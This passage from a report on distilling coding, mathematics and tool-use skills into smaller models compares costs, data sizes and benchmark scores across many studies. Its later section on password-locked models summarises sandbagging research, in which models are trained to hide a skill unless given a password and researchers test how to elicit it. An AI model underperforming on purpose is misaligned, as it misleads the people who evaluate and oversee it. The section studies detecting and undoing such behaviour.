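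Including training, a trajectory costs $0.52 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $0.17 from GLM-4.6 and $0.09 from GLM-4.5-Air if the developer pays for access to the models. Running GLM-4.5-Air on rented chips costs $0.19 per trajectory. The paid-access estimates cover one attempt per trajectory, but every second attempt requires a first, so a developer who trained only on second attempts would pay roughly twice as much for generation. At 35 requests each, the 16,000 trajectories in the table correspond to 560,000 exchanges, or about twice that if first attempts are counted.

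Shen and colleagues trained the same student model on datasets of seven sizes, all from GLM-4.5-Air. They averaged the score for each size over three random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The costs below are for rented chips.

| Trajectories | Cost | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 750 | $140 | 36.4% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
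| 4,200 | $784 | 41.8% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first 400 trajectories added about 9 points for $75, while the last 8,600 added 2.6 points for $1,600. Beyond 400 trajectories, each doubling of the data added about 2.5 points on average, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. Individual steps in the table are less reliable than the overall trend because repeated runs typically differ by a point or so.

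The curve that Shen and colleagues fitted to these results is

y = c − a · x⁻ᵇ,

where *y* is the score, *x* is the cost in thousands of dollars, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. As spending grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches *c*, which came out at about 70%. That ceiling is far above any score they measured, and the curve becomes unreliable soon after the data end. For example, they used it to predict the cost of reaching 50.0%, the score of an open-weight coding model called Devstral-Small-2. For the same teacher on rented chips, one appendix gives $15,000 and another gives $47,000.

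A stronger teacher improved the student only slightly. GLM-4.6 scored 60.8% under SERA's test conditions, compared with 50.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. But with 16,000 trajectories, its student scored 47.1%, half a point more than the weaker teacher's student. Shen and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher helps mainly when the dataset is large.

Narrowing the skill helped more. Shen and colleagues trained a student on 8,000 trajectories, all from Django, a web framework that accounts for 231 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They put the cost of 8,000 trajectories at around $1,300. They had generated at least 46,000 but lacked the computing power to train on all of them. The student resolved 52.2% of the Django issues, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. Students trained on general data didn't reach that level even with 16,000 trajectories. The approach worked about as well for SymPy,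 but on Sphinx the student stayed 6 points behind the teacher. All three projects are public, so the student had probably seen their code in pretraining. A private project might be harder to learn.

### Why SWE-smith scores 32.6% in one paper and 40.2% in another

SERA retrained and retested a Qwen 2.5 student using SWE-smith's method and reports a score of 32.6% in its cost comparison. The SWE-smith paper reported 40.2%. Neither paper explains the gap, but a difference between the two tests probably accounts for much of it.

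When Yang and colleagues tested their student, they kept only the five most recent tool outputs in its input. This removed older file contents and error messages, so the student could take up to 75 steps without running out of room. Shen and colleagues kept the full record but limited it to 32,000 tokens, which an agent can use up by opening several large files before it has fixed anything. They chose this rule because deleting old outputs forces the server to recompute stored results, which uses a lot of processing, and makes it harder to see how much text a model needs.

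Shen and colleagues also used more training data, with 6,402 trajectories to Yang and colleagues' 5,016. Yang and colleagues started with 6,457 successful attempts but kept at most three per task, because repeated easy tasks made the student worse. Shen and colleagues' set may therefore have been close to Yang's unfiltered one.

The choice of score matters because Shen and colleagues claim that their method is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith's. This compares the $3,395 cost of SWE-smith's student with the $60 they say SERA would need to match it. Cheaper trajectories account for less than a factor of three. The rest comes from needing only about 320 of them, but the two students had to improve by very different amounts. Qwen 3 starts at 24.4% and needs to gain only 8 points, while Yang and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 student started at about 7%.

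With the original 40.2% as the target, SERA would need between 3,000 and 4,200 trajectories, at a cost of $560 to $784. SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories would cost about $2,600 at the same prices. SERA would still be cheaper, but by a factor of three to five. (Even this comparison is unfair to SERA, whose students took the stricter test.)

### The same data with a different student

Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 on SWE-smith's trajectories, and it scored 25.3%, less than a point higher than before training. Roughly the same data had raised Qwen 2.5 Coder's score by 33 points in the original study. Qwen 3 could already do much of what these trajectories teach, and Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's method was unintentionally tuned to the older model.

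Changing the teacher and the student together can have an even larger effect. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, and trained the same student model separately on each set of trajectories. The resulting models scored 54.8% and 54.6%, while the original studies had reached 20.6% and 40.2% with the same tasks, so most of the progress since then didn't depend on better tasks. Scale-SWE's own tasks, which come from 5,200 projects, added another 9 points.

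Scores for the same model vary between studies, even before training. GLM-4.7-Flash has a published score of 59.2% but scored 40.4% when Zheng and colleagues tested it and 37.3% in SERA's test. Zhao and colleagues' trained student dropped from 64.0% to 59.2% when Ahmad and colleagues tested it in their own scaffold. For these reasons, dividing the gains in the first table by the number of trajectories wouldn't give a meaningful gain per trajectory.

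Zhao and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both used Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct as a student, which allows the closest thing to a fair comparison between two studies. In Ahmad and colleagues' scaffold, Zhao and colleagues' Scale-SWE student scored 59.2% after training on 71,000 trajectories from 25,000 pull requests. Ahmad and colleagues' own student scored 56.0% after training on a reported 24,000 trajectories from 4,500 pull requests, a count that seems to include only Python. The student trained on about three times as much Python data therefore scored about 3 points higher. The teachers differed, so the amount of data may not be the only reason, but the gain is close to what SERA's curve would predict.

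Results within single studies are easier to interpret, and they also show diminishing returns. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that extra trajectories helped most when there were few to begin with, and larger students gained more from them. Zheng and colleagues ranked Nebius's successful trajectories by quality and trained Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B on the best of them. It scored 46.2% with the top 5% (about 1,600 trajectories), 50.2% with the top 10%, 49.2% with the top 30% and 51.0% with all 32,161. The last 29,000 trajectories added less than a point, but they were also the lowest ranked.

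### Getting more from the same attempts

A small training set can require a large amount of generation. Zheng and colleagues got their best results from about 3,200 trajectories. They chose these from 32,161 successes in 67,074 attempts, or about 21 attempts for every trajectory used.

Their ranking favours trajectories in which the agent reads code before editing it, runs a test afterwards, rarely issues commands that fail, and makes a small final change. It also spreads the selection over different types of issue. A language model then scores each stretch of a trajectory. The low-scoring stretches stay in the student's input, but the student isn't trained to reproduce them.

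| Student | Untrained | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | 25.2% | 26.6% | 39.6% | 36.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4% | 39.6% | 51.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B | 44.8% | 41.2% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

A random tenth of the data was nearly useless, and two of the students scored lower after training on it than before. Training on the selected tenth gave higher scores than training on the full set every time. Zheng and colleagues chose their cut-offs by testing Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, which inflates the result in the bottom row. The same cut-offs also worked for the other students and on SWE-bench Pro.

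These results are hard to reconcile with SERA's. Shen and colleagues gained 15 points by training on 3,000 trajectories without much selection, and simple filters for long edits or long tool outputs made no difference on general data. The two teams used different students, teachers and training settings, including a learning rate two and a half times higher in SERA, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Selection may help some students much more than others.

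Failed attempts are also useful training data. Only 65,244 of the trajectories in Open-SWE-Traces solved their issue. Ahmad and colleagues trained one student on these successes alone and another on all the trajectories. The second student did better in every comparison, by about 2 to 3 points on Verified and more than 7 on a test covering other programming languages. The full set was about three times as large, so these gains don't show that a failure is as useful as a success.

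*From Patches to Trajectories* goes further and turns the teacher's failures into successes. Ordinary rejection sampling yields no training data from a task that the teacher never solves, and Qwen3-Coder 480B failed 70.2% of SWE-Gym's tasks in one pass. But each task comes with a human programmer's fix, which contains clues about what the teacher missed.

A model first reads the human fix and lists, in a workable order, the facts someone would need to discover before making it. The teacher never sees the fix or the list and works in stretches of ten steps. The program generates several versions of each stretch, and in some of them another model rewrites a single step to lead towards the next undiscovered fact. The program picks the shortest version that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and continues from there. A finished trajectory still has to pass the tests.

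One task involved moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function ignored users' filters and returned everything. Working alone, the teacher looked for the bug in the wrong part of the code, spent about a hundred more steps there and broke an existing test. In the guided version, the rewritten step checked how a neighbouring function read its filters. The buggy function read them differently, and copying the neighbouring function's method fixed the bug in one line.

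The rewritten steps could easily give away the answer, so a check rejects any step that mentions a file or function that hasn't yet appeared in the record, or that draws a conclusion the record doesn't support. When the researchers removed this check, the student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, presumably because it learned to make leaps it couldn't justify on new tasks.

With ordinary rejection sampling, the same student scored 39.6%. It scored 42.4% with an equal number of guided trajectories and 50.4% with all 1,800. The smaller guided set was a random sample of the full one, so it already contained hard tasks. The further 8 points therefore came from having nearly three times as many trajectories. The method could produce that many only because it recovered tasks the teacher couldn't solve by itself.

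Running the teacher more often helped much less than the guided method. After four ordinary passes, the teacher had solved 34.3% of the tasks at least once, up from about 29% after one pass, and the student scored 43.2%. The four passes took 272 GPU-hours, while the guided method took 226. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary method because the researchers kept only one success per task. But repeated attempts mostly solved the same tasks, and extra copies of easy tasks had done little for students in earlier studies.

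### The compute behind Scale-SWE

Zhao and colleagues' 71,498 trajectories contain about 3.5 billion tokens, or 49,000 each. DeepSeek-V3.2 belongs to a series of models that use 37 billion parameters on each token. By the rule that running a model costs 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the generation compute for these trajectories was about

2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Training the student takes less compute than generating the trajectories. The student uses about 3.3 billion parameters per token, so one pass through the 3.5 billion tokens of data takes 6 × 3.3 × 10⁹ × 3.5 × 10⁹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining takes far more compute than either step. For the 10-billion-parameter student in the earlier example, it took over 2,000 times the compute needed to generate these trajectories.

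The estimate leaves out failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues used nothing from about 53,500 of the 125,000 attempts (five at each of 25,000 tasks). If the failed attempts were as long as the successful ones, including them would raise the total to 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In Nebius's earlier data, failed attempts had almost twice as many steps as successful ones, and the same ratio here would raise the total to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

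The estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁰ also assumes that the server stores its intermediate results between requests. If it doesn't, the work would be about 24 times as much, judging by the token counts in SERA's sample, and the estimate would rise to around 6 × 10²¹. The estimate also leaves out the extra computation that long texts need.

The largest omission may be the work of making the tasks. A language model screened the pull requests, and agents then set up the environments, wrote tests and described each problem. Each of the 100,000 finished tasks took at least one run to write the tests and another to write the description. That is at least 200,000 runs, more than the number of attempts at solving the tasks. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many tokens this stage used. A developer who reuses the finished tasks doesn't have to repeat it.

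Scale-SWE's compute is also far above the minimum. The 1,800 trajectories in *From Patches to Trajectories* average 64,000 tokens, and their teacher uses 35 billion parameters per token. Generating only the text kept in those trajectories would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a thirtieth of the figure for Scale-SWE, though searching for good versions of each stretch multiplied the compute actually used.

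### Teachers that anyone can run

SWE-Gym and SWE-smith used closed models, Claude and GPT-4o, which are available only through their developers' services. Among the studies from 2026 whose teachers appear in the table, only SWE-Next used closed models. The others used GLM, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen, which are open-weight models from Chinese companies.

Price is one reason for the change. Shen and colleagues also point out that closed services often hide the model's full reasoning, which was the most valuable part of their data, and may change a model without notice, which prevents exact replication. GLM-4.5-Air runs on eight H100 chips, or on two in a compressed form. It was also the better teacher. SERA's student scored 38.5% with about 4,900 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 30.0% with about 4,800 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the two teachers perform similarly on the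 benchmark.

A developer who runs the teacher on private or rented chips sends no requests to an AI provider, so no provider can count how much output the developer uses. Many developers don't need to run a teacher at all, because they can download published trajectories. Ai2 has released more than 200,000 and NVIDIA another 207,489. Zheng and colleagues trained their students entirely on data that Nebius had put online.

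The teacher's ability still limits what a student can learn. Shen and colleagues found that students could slightly exceed their teachers on a single project, but they expect such gains to level off. For coding, the limit was already high in early 2026. Ahmad and colleagues list the open-weight MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2% on Verified, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model in their comparison. A closed teacher is necessary only for ability that open-weight models don't yet have.

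## Do mathematics and tool use need as little?

The 2026 student models for coding trained on thousands of trajectories, often 50,000 tokens or longer. Mathematics has needed much less text. In early 2025, two teams each used about a thousand worked solutions to raise a model's score on a hard school competition by more than 20 points. For tool use, one team reported a large gain from 78 examples, but its evidence is weaker.

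### A thousand worked solutions

Both teams tested their students on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer each one and show its reasoning. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that a Qwen2.5 model could answer without further training, which left 24,496. Then they repeatedly picked a random subject and a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects.

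The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. The better-known figure of 56.7% includes a trick that needs no teacher. When the student is about to stop reasoning, the program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

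In the subjects for which the paper lists token counts, a solution averages about 5,000 tokens, so the training set of 1,000 solutions holds about 5 million, as many as 80 of the coding trajectories in *From Patches to Trajectories*. But the teacher wrote 59,000 solutions, from which those 1,000 were selected. The selection seems to have mattered, since a student trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%, compared with 50% for the selected set. A student trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, which is one more problem solved out of 30, but training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the full set's score relative to the selected set's runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

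A week later, the team had another teacher, DeepSeek's R1, answer the same 1,000 questions. The new student, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, where the original had scored 26.7%. If each question took one attempt, R1 contributed only 1,000 exchanges. Not every strong teacher works as well. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenThoughts* that a student trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the same questions scored only 40.0% on AIME 2024.

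*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same student as *s1* on 817 examples. The student's score on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The abstract gives the starting score as 6.5%, but that was the student's score after training on 100,000 solutions from another dataset, which had made it worse. *s1* reports 26.7% for the untrained student, so part of the larger gain in *LIMO* comes from how the two teams ran the test.

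LIMO's selection was far more demanding. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only problems on which much stronger models often failed. If the 7B model wrote 1,000 tokens on each of ten million problems, that first filter alone would take

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ × 10³ = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about half the compute behind Scale-SWE's successful trajectories. A single training pass over 5 million tokens with a 32B student takes about 10¹⁸.

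The solutions in this first version came partly from human experts and partly from models, including variants of the student itself, so it isn't pure distillation. A later version is closer. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that it takes solutions from R1 and two other reasoning models, keeps the best one for each of 2,125 problems and trains on the top 800.

### What the larger sets bought

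DeepSeek trained the distilled students it released with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on about 800,000 examples. NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning dataset is larger. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues took 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum and had R1 and another open-weight model, QwQ-32B, write up to 32 solutions to each. Of the 5.2 million solutions generated, they kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. They used a further 2.3 million examples to teach the students to run code or to choose between candidate solutions.

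All the students in the table are 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The first three rows come from Muennighoff and colleagues and the last two from Moshkov and colleagues.

| Training set | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | several, and people | 56.3% | 44.6% |
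| R1 distilled | 800,000 | R1 | 66.9% | 51.8% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.5 million | mainly R1 and QwQ-32B | 76.5% | 62.5% |

On AIME 2025, training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples gave almost no improvement over training on the thousand in s1.1. On AIME 2024, the size of the gap depends on who ran the test. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's student at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, so its lead over s1.1 could be 16 points or 2. OpenMathReasoning produced a clearer gain and brought the student close to its teachers, which scored 64.3% and 66.5% on AIME 2025.

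Smaller students gained much more from the extra data. Moshkov and colleagues compared their students with DeepSeek's at four sizes:

| Student | R1 distilled, AIME 2025 | OpenMathReasoning, AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.4% | 49.5% | 28.1 |
| 7B | 38.6% | 61.2% | 22.6 |
| 14B | 48.4% | 63.0% | 14.6 |
| 32B | 51.8% | 62.5% | 10.7 |

With OpenMathReasoning, the 7B student did about as well as the 32B one. Much of the benefit of the additional millions of examples was getting the same ability in a smaller model. Unlike DeepSeek's set, OpenMathReasoning is all mathematics, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone.

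*OpenThoughts* describes four generations of training data for a 7B student. The student's AIME 2025 score rose from 12.7% with 17,000 examples to 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with a million and 53.3% with 1.2 million. The last step added 15 points with only a fifth more data, because Guha and colleagues had run over a thousand experiments on which questions and teachers to use. They found, for instance, that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on several benchmarks.

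Keeping the final recipe fixed gives a fairer measure of quantity. The student scored 8.0% before training and 41.0% after training on 100,000 examples. The next 1.1 million examples added 12 points, so the returns diminish much as they do in coding. In a sample of 12,000 examples, the reasoning averaged 11,600 tokens, which implies about 14 billion tokens for the full set. Generating that many with a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times the figure for Scale-SWE's successful trajectories.

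Surveys from 2026 support the small-data results only for large students. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* cites a finding that models with 3B parameters or fewer struggle to learn from long solutions and do better with a mixture of long and short ones. OpenMathReasoning's 1.5B student still reached a high score, but it started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics and was trained on several million examples.

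### Tool use: 78 examples or 1.5 million

A small training set can also help produce a large one. Moshkov and colleagues wanted solutions that ran Python code for the heavy calculations, but R1 and QwQ-32B didn't write them, whatever the prompt. The LIMO student, trained on only 817 examples, still followed instructions well enough to attempt them. It produced 1.2 million solutions, most of which used code badly or not at all, and strict filtering left 15,000. After training on those, QwQ-32B could write better ones, and another round brought the total to 1.7 million. The resulting 14B student scored 74.6% on a set of competition problems by majority vote over 64 attempts when it could run code, compared with 62.9% without.

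In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the small-data approach to agents. They gathered 60 requests from developers and researchers and added 18 that GPT-5 had written from pull requests. Four doctoral students then worked through all 78 with GPT-5, repeating each until it succeeded. The records average 42,400 tokens and total 3.3 million, fewer than in s1's training set. After training on them, the student model, GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, improved from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of software and research tasks. It scored 47.8% when trained instead on 10,000 examples from another dataset.

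However, AgencyBench provides only limited evidence. It has only ten tasks, and the team behind LIMI helped create it. The training records and the test used the same command-line program, an advantage the rival training sets presumably lacked. The paper's example request is to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent, and one of the ten test tasks is to build the same game in the same way. If that request was among the 78, the student had trained on a worked answer to a tenth of the test.

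The results on other benchmarks are much less impressive. The paper reports an average of 57.2% for the trained student against 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but these averages include AgencyBench. On the seven other measures alone, covering customer service, coding and scientific computing, the averages are 45.6% and 42.1%. Xiao and colleagues also ran those tests without their command-line program. The untrained model then scored 48.7%, better than the trained one had managed with the program, and training added only 1.3 points. Most of what the student learned was probably how to work in one particular scaffold. (SWE-Gym's 491 records had a similar effect in coding.)

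At the other extreme, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) published 1,527,259 trajectories in *TOUCAN*. They started with about 2,800 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services, and kept the 495 that worked without special credentials. Five open-weight models wrote tasks for these tools, and three (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) carried them out. Because the tasks had no test suites, simple rules checked whether the agent had called the right tools in the right order, and a model judged whether the agent had done what the user asked.

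The student models, all versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, were tested on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs.

| Student | Overall, before → after | Multi-turn tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.1% → 58.3% | 12.9% → 22.6% |
| 14B | 57.7% → 65.1% | 19.8% → 35.3% |
| 32B | 61.7% → 70.5% | 26.4% → 46.5% |

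Most of the gain came from multi-turn tasks, in which the model makes a series of calls over a conversation. On one set of single calls, the 7B student's score fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. BFCL scores those calls by comparing their structure with an expected answer, so they test the form of a call more than whether the agent can finish a job. Every score on another part of the benchmark is a multiple of one eighteenth, so that part appears to have only 18 questions.

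LIMI's 78 examples and Toucan's 1.5 million can't be directly compared as the amount of data needed to teach the same skill. LIMI's student was at least eleven times the size of Toucan's and already worked well as an agent. Xu and colleagues trained on mixtures drawn from their collection, so 1.5 million is the size of the collection and possibly much more than any student was trained on. The benefit of Toucan also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, scored 69.3% overall without Toucan data, about a point below the older model trained on Toucan.

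### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In all these studies the teacher wrote the training text. On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher processes the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. If *x* is the problem and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens the student wrote, the score for one token is

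sₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose the student is working out 7 × 8 and writes "54", a token to which it gave a probability of 30% and the teacher gives 0.1%. The score is log(0.001 / 0.3), or about −5.7, and training makes that token less likely. If the student writes "56", to which it gave 50% and the teacher gives 99%, the score is +0.7 and the token becomes more likely. Because on-policy distillation scores each token, the student gets feedback on where the solution went wrong, whereas ordinary RL would give it a single grade for the whole solution, which may run to thousands of tokens.

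SFT is mathematically close to on-policy distillation. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) starts from the same difference of logarithms, but with tokens that the teacher wrote. The teacher's term doesn't depend on the student, so training can ignore it, which leaves the usual SFT loss. The practical difference is that on-policy distillation corrects the student in situations that its own errors led to, which a good teacher's solutions might never reach.

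On-policy distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model in mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which a model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 GPU-hours for RL. It also analyzes a 2025 post by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, in which an 8-billion-parameter student reached 70% on the same exam in about 150 training steps. The post estimated a 9- to 30-fold reduction in compute, with the lower figure for developers who already have SFT data. But that student had first been through SFT on 400,000 prompts answered by a teacher, so the 150 steps were only the last part of the transfer.

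As when a teacher only grades answers, a count of the text it writes misses most of its contribution. For example, a student might make 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and have a teacher of 32 billion parameters score them all. The teacher processes 100 million tokens and writes none. Yet it still performs

2 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

the same as if it had written all that text. A count of output tokens would record almost nothing, while a count of input tokens or FLOP would record the full amount.

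Using a teacher adds only modestly to the developer's compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts one forward pass by the student, one by the teacher and one backward pass for each update. RL needs the same number of passes because it typically compares the student with an earlier copy of itself, so the teacher adds compute only because it is larger than that copy.

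On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone running an open-weight teacher can compute them, but a service that returns only finished replies doesn't supply them. The simplest version also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *SimCT* (2026) is designed for pairs that don't. It still uses some teacher-written text, because it first trains the student on 10,000 examples from each teacher, 5,800 in mathematics and 4,200 in coding.

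### What makes a skill cheap to transfer

The student's earlier training matters most. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, on the same LIMO examples, and it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5. The two models have the same architecture, but Qwen2.5 had much better mathematical and programming data in pretraining. More teacher output can partly make up for a weaker starting model. With 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025, still 11 points below the Qwen2.5 student trained on the same data.

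Short tasks take fewer tokens and requests. A mathematics solution needs one exchange and, in s1's set, about 5,000 tokens, while SERA's coding trajectories averaged 35 exchanges and were up to 32,000 tokens long. Trimming long solutions to save tokens makes the students worse, though. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the average solution shrank from 11,600 tokens to 300 and the students' scores fell by about half. Training only on solutions that were naturally under 2,048 tokens lowered scores by a third.

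Answers that a program can check help less than one might expect, at least for SFT. Nearly half of s1's solutions were wrong, and in *OpenThoughts* no method of filtering answers clearly beat keeping them all. Checking an earlier OpenThoughts set lowered the average score of a 7B student from 45.0% to 41.9%, but raised that of a 32B student from 62.1% to 64.5%. Known answers are more useful before training, because they show which problems the student can't yet solve, and both s1 and LIMO looked for such problems. Tool-use tasks often have no single right answer, so Toucan used another model to judge whether each task was done.

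## Why can so few examples move a skill so far, and how narrow is the result?

The same LIMO examples helped Qwen2.5 far more than the older Qwen1.5, which had worse pretraining data. Qwen2.5 may already have had the skill and learned from the examples when to use it and in what form (elicitation). Or the examples may have added ability that Qwen2.5 was better prepared to absorb (acquisition).

### What each explanation predicts

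If training only elicits a skill, a few examples should be enough and more should add little. Mistakes in the examples shouldn't matter much. Students with better pretraining should gain the most, and the gain should extend to problems unlike those in the training set.

If training adds ability, the data needed should grow with the amount there is to learn, and wrong examples should do harm. A weak student should be able to catch up, given enough data. The gains should be largest on tasks close to the examples.

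Since benchmark scores can't separate the two, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information training puts into a model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits and a probability of 1 in 4 costs 2. Their measure is

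EDL = Σ (cᵢ − c*),

where cᵢ is the cost of answer *i* just before the model first trains on it, and c* is the average cost of a new answer once training is over.

Suppose each example takes 10 bits to encode at the start of training and 2 at the end. If the figure drops to 2 after five examples, the EDL is 5 × 8 = 40 bits. If it falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the average excess is 4 bits and the EDL is 40,000 bits. Both models start and finish at the same level, but the slower one took in a thousand times as much information. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to look like the fast case, which would make it feasible for people with few resources. Their paper consists of proofs and toy models, so it defines the difference but doesn't show which kind of training a real project involved.

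The training method doesn't show whether a skill was created or elicited either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced otherwise, while RL may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

### Skills locked behind a password

Elicitation is easiest to study when researchers know the model already has the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming case, a 7B DeepSeek model learned to imitate a 1B model's poor answers unless it saw the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers, without the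 password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the lost skill, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues think this may be because a full written solution contains more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorise. If so, agent trajectories should be especially efficient demonstrations, since each can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

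Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and unlocking one skill could unlock another, even one with a different password. Weak demonstrations limited the recovery. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many answers they trained on. Rewarding good answers, without any demonstrations, often worked too, unless the locked model's visible answers were so poor that it never produced a good one. So if a student already has a skill, a developer who can grade its attempts may not need a teacher.

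*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly confirms these results. Its method, which changes a model's internal activity as the model runs, did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance on two locked Mistral models, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always bring out a skill the model already has. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), full fine-tuning brought two locked Mistral models to average accuracies of only 28.2% and 17.8%, and the first figure varied widely between runs. Five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought the same models to 57.8% and 51.4%. A student that gains little from a small dataset may therefore still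 have the skill.

Skills are probably easier to elicit from locked models than from ordinary ones. The training that locked Greenblatt and colleagues' models also taught them to do the task well when they saw the password, which may have made the hidden skill easier to elicit. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own locked models.

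Although these experiments prove that a few examples can bring out a skill the model already has, the skill may not have been there in every case where a few examples worked.

### Wrong answers in the right order

If the examples in a reasoning dataset mainly pass on knowledge, false statements in them should hurt the student. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from an early version of QwQ-32B, then repeating the training on copies damaged in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

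| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
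| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

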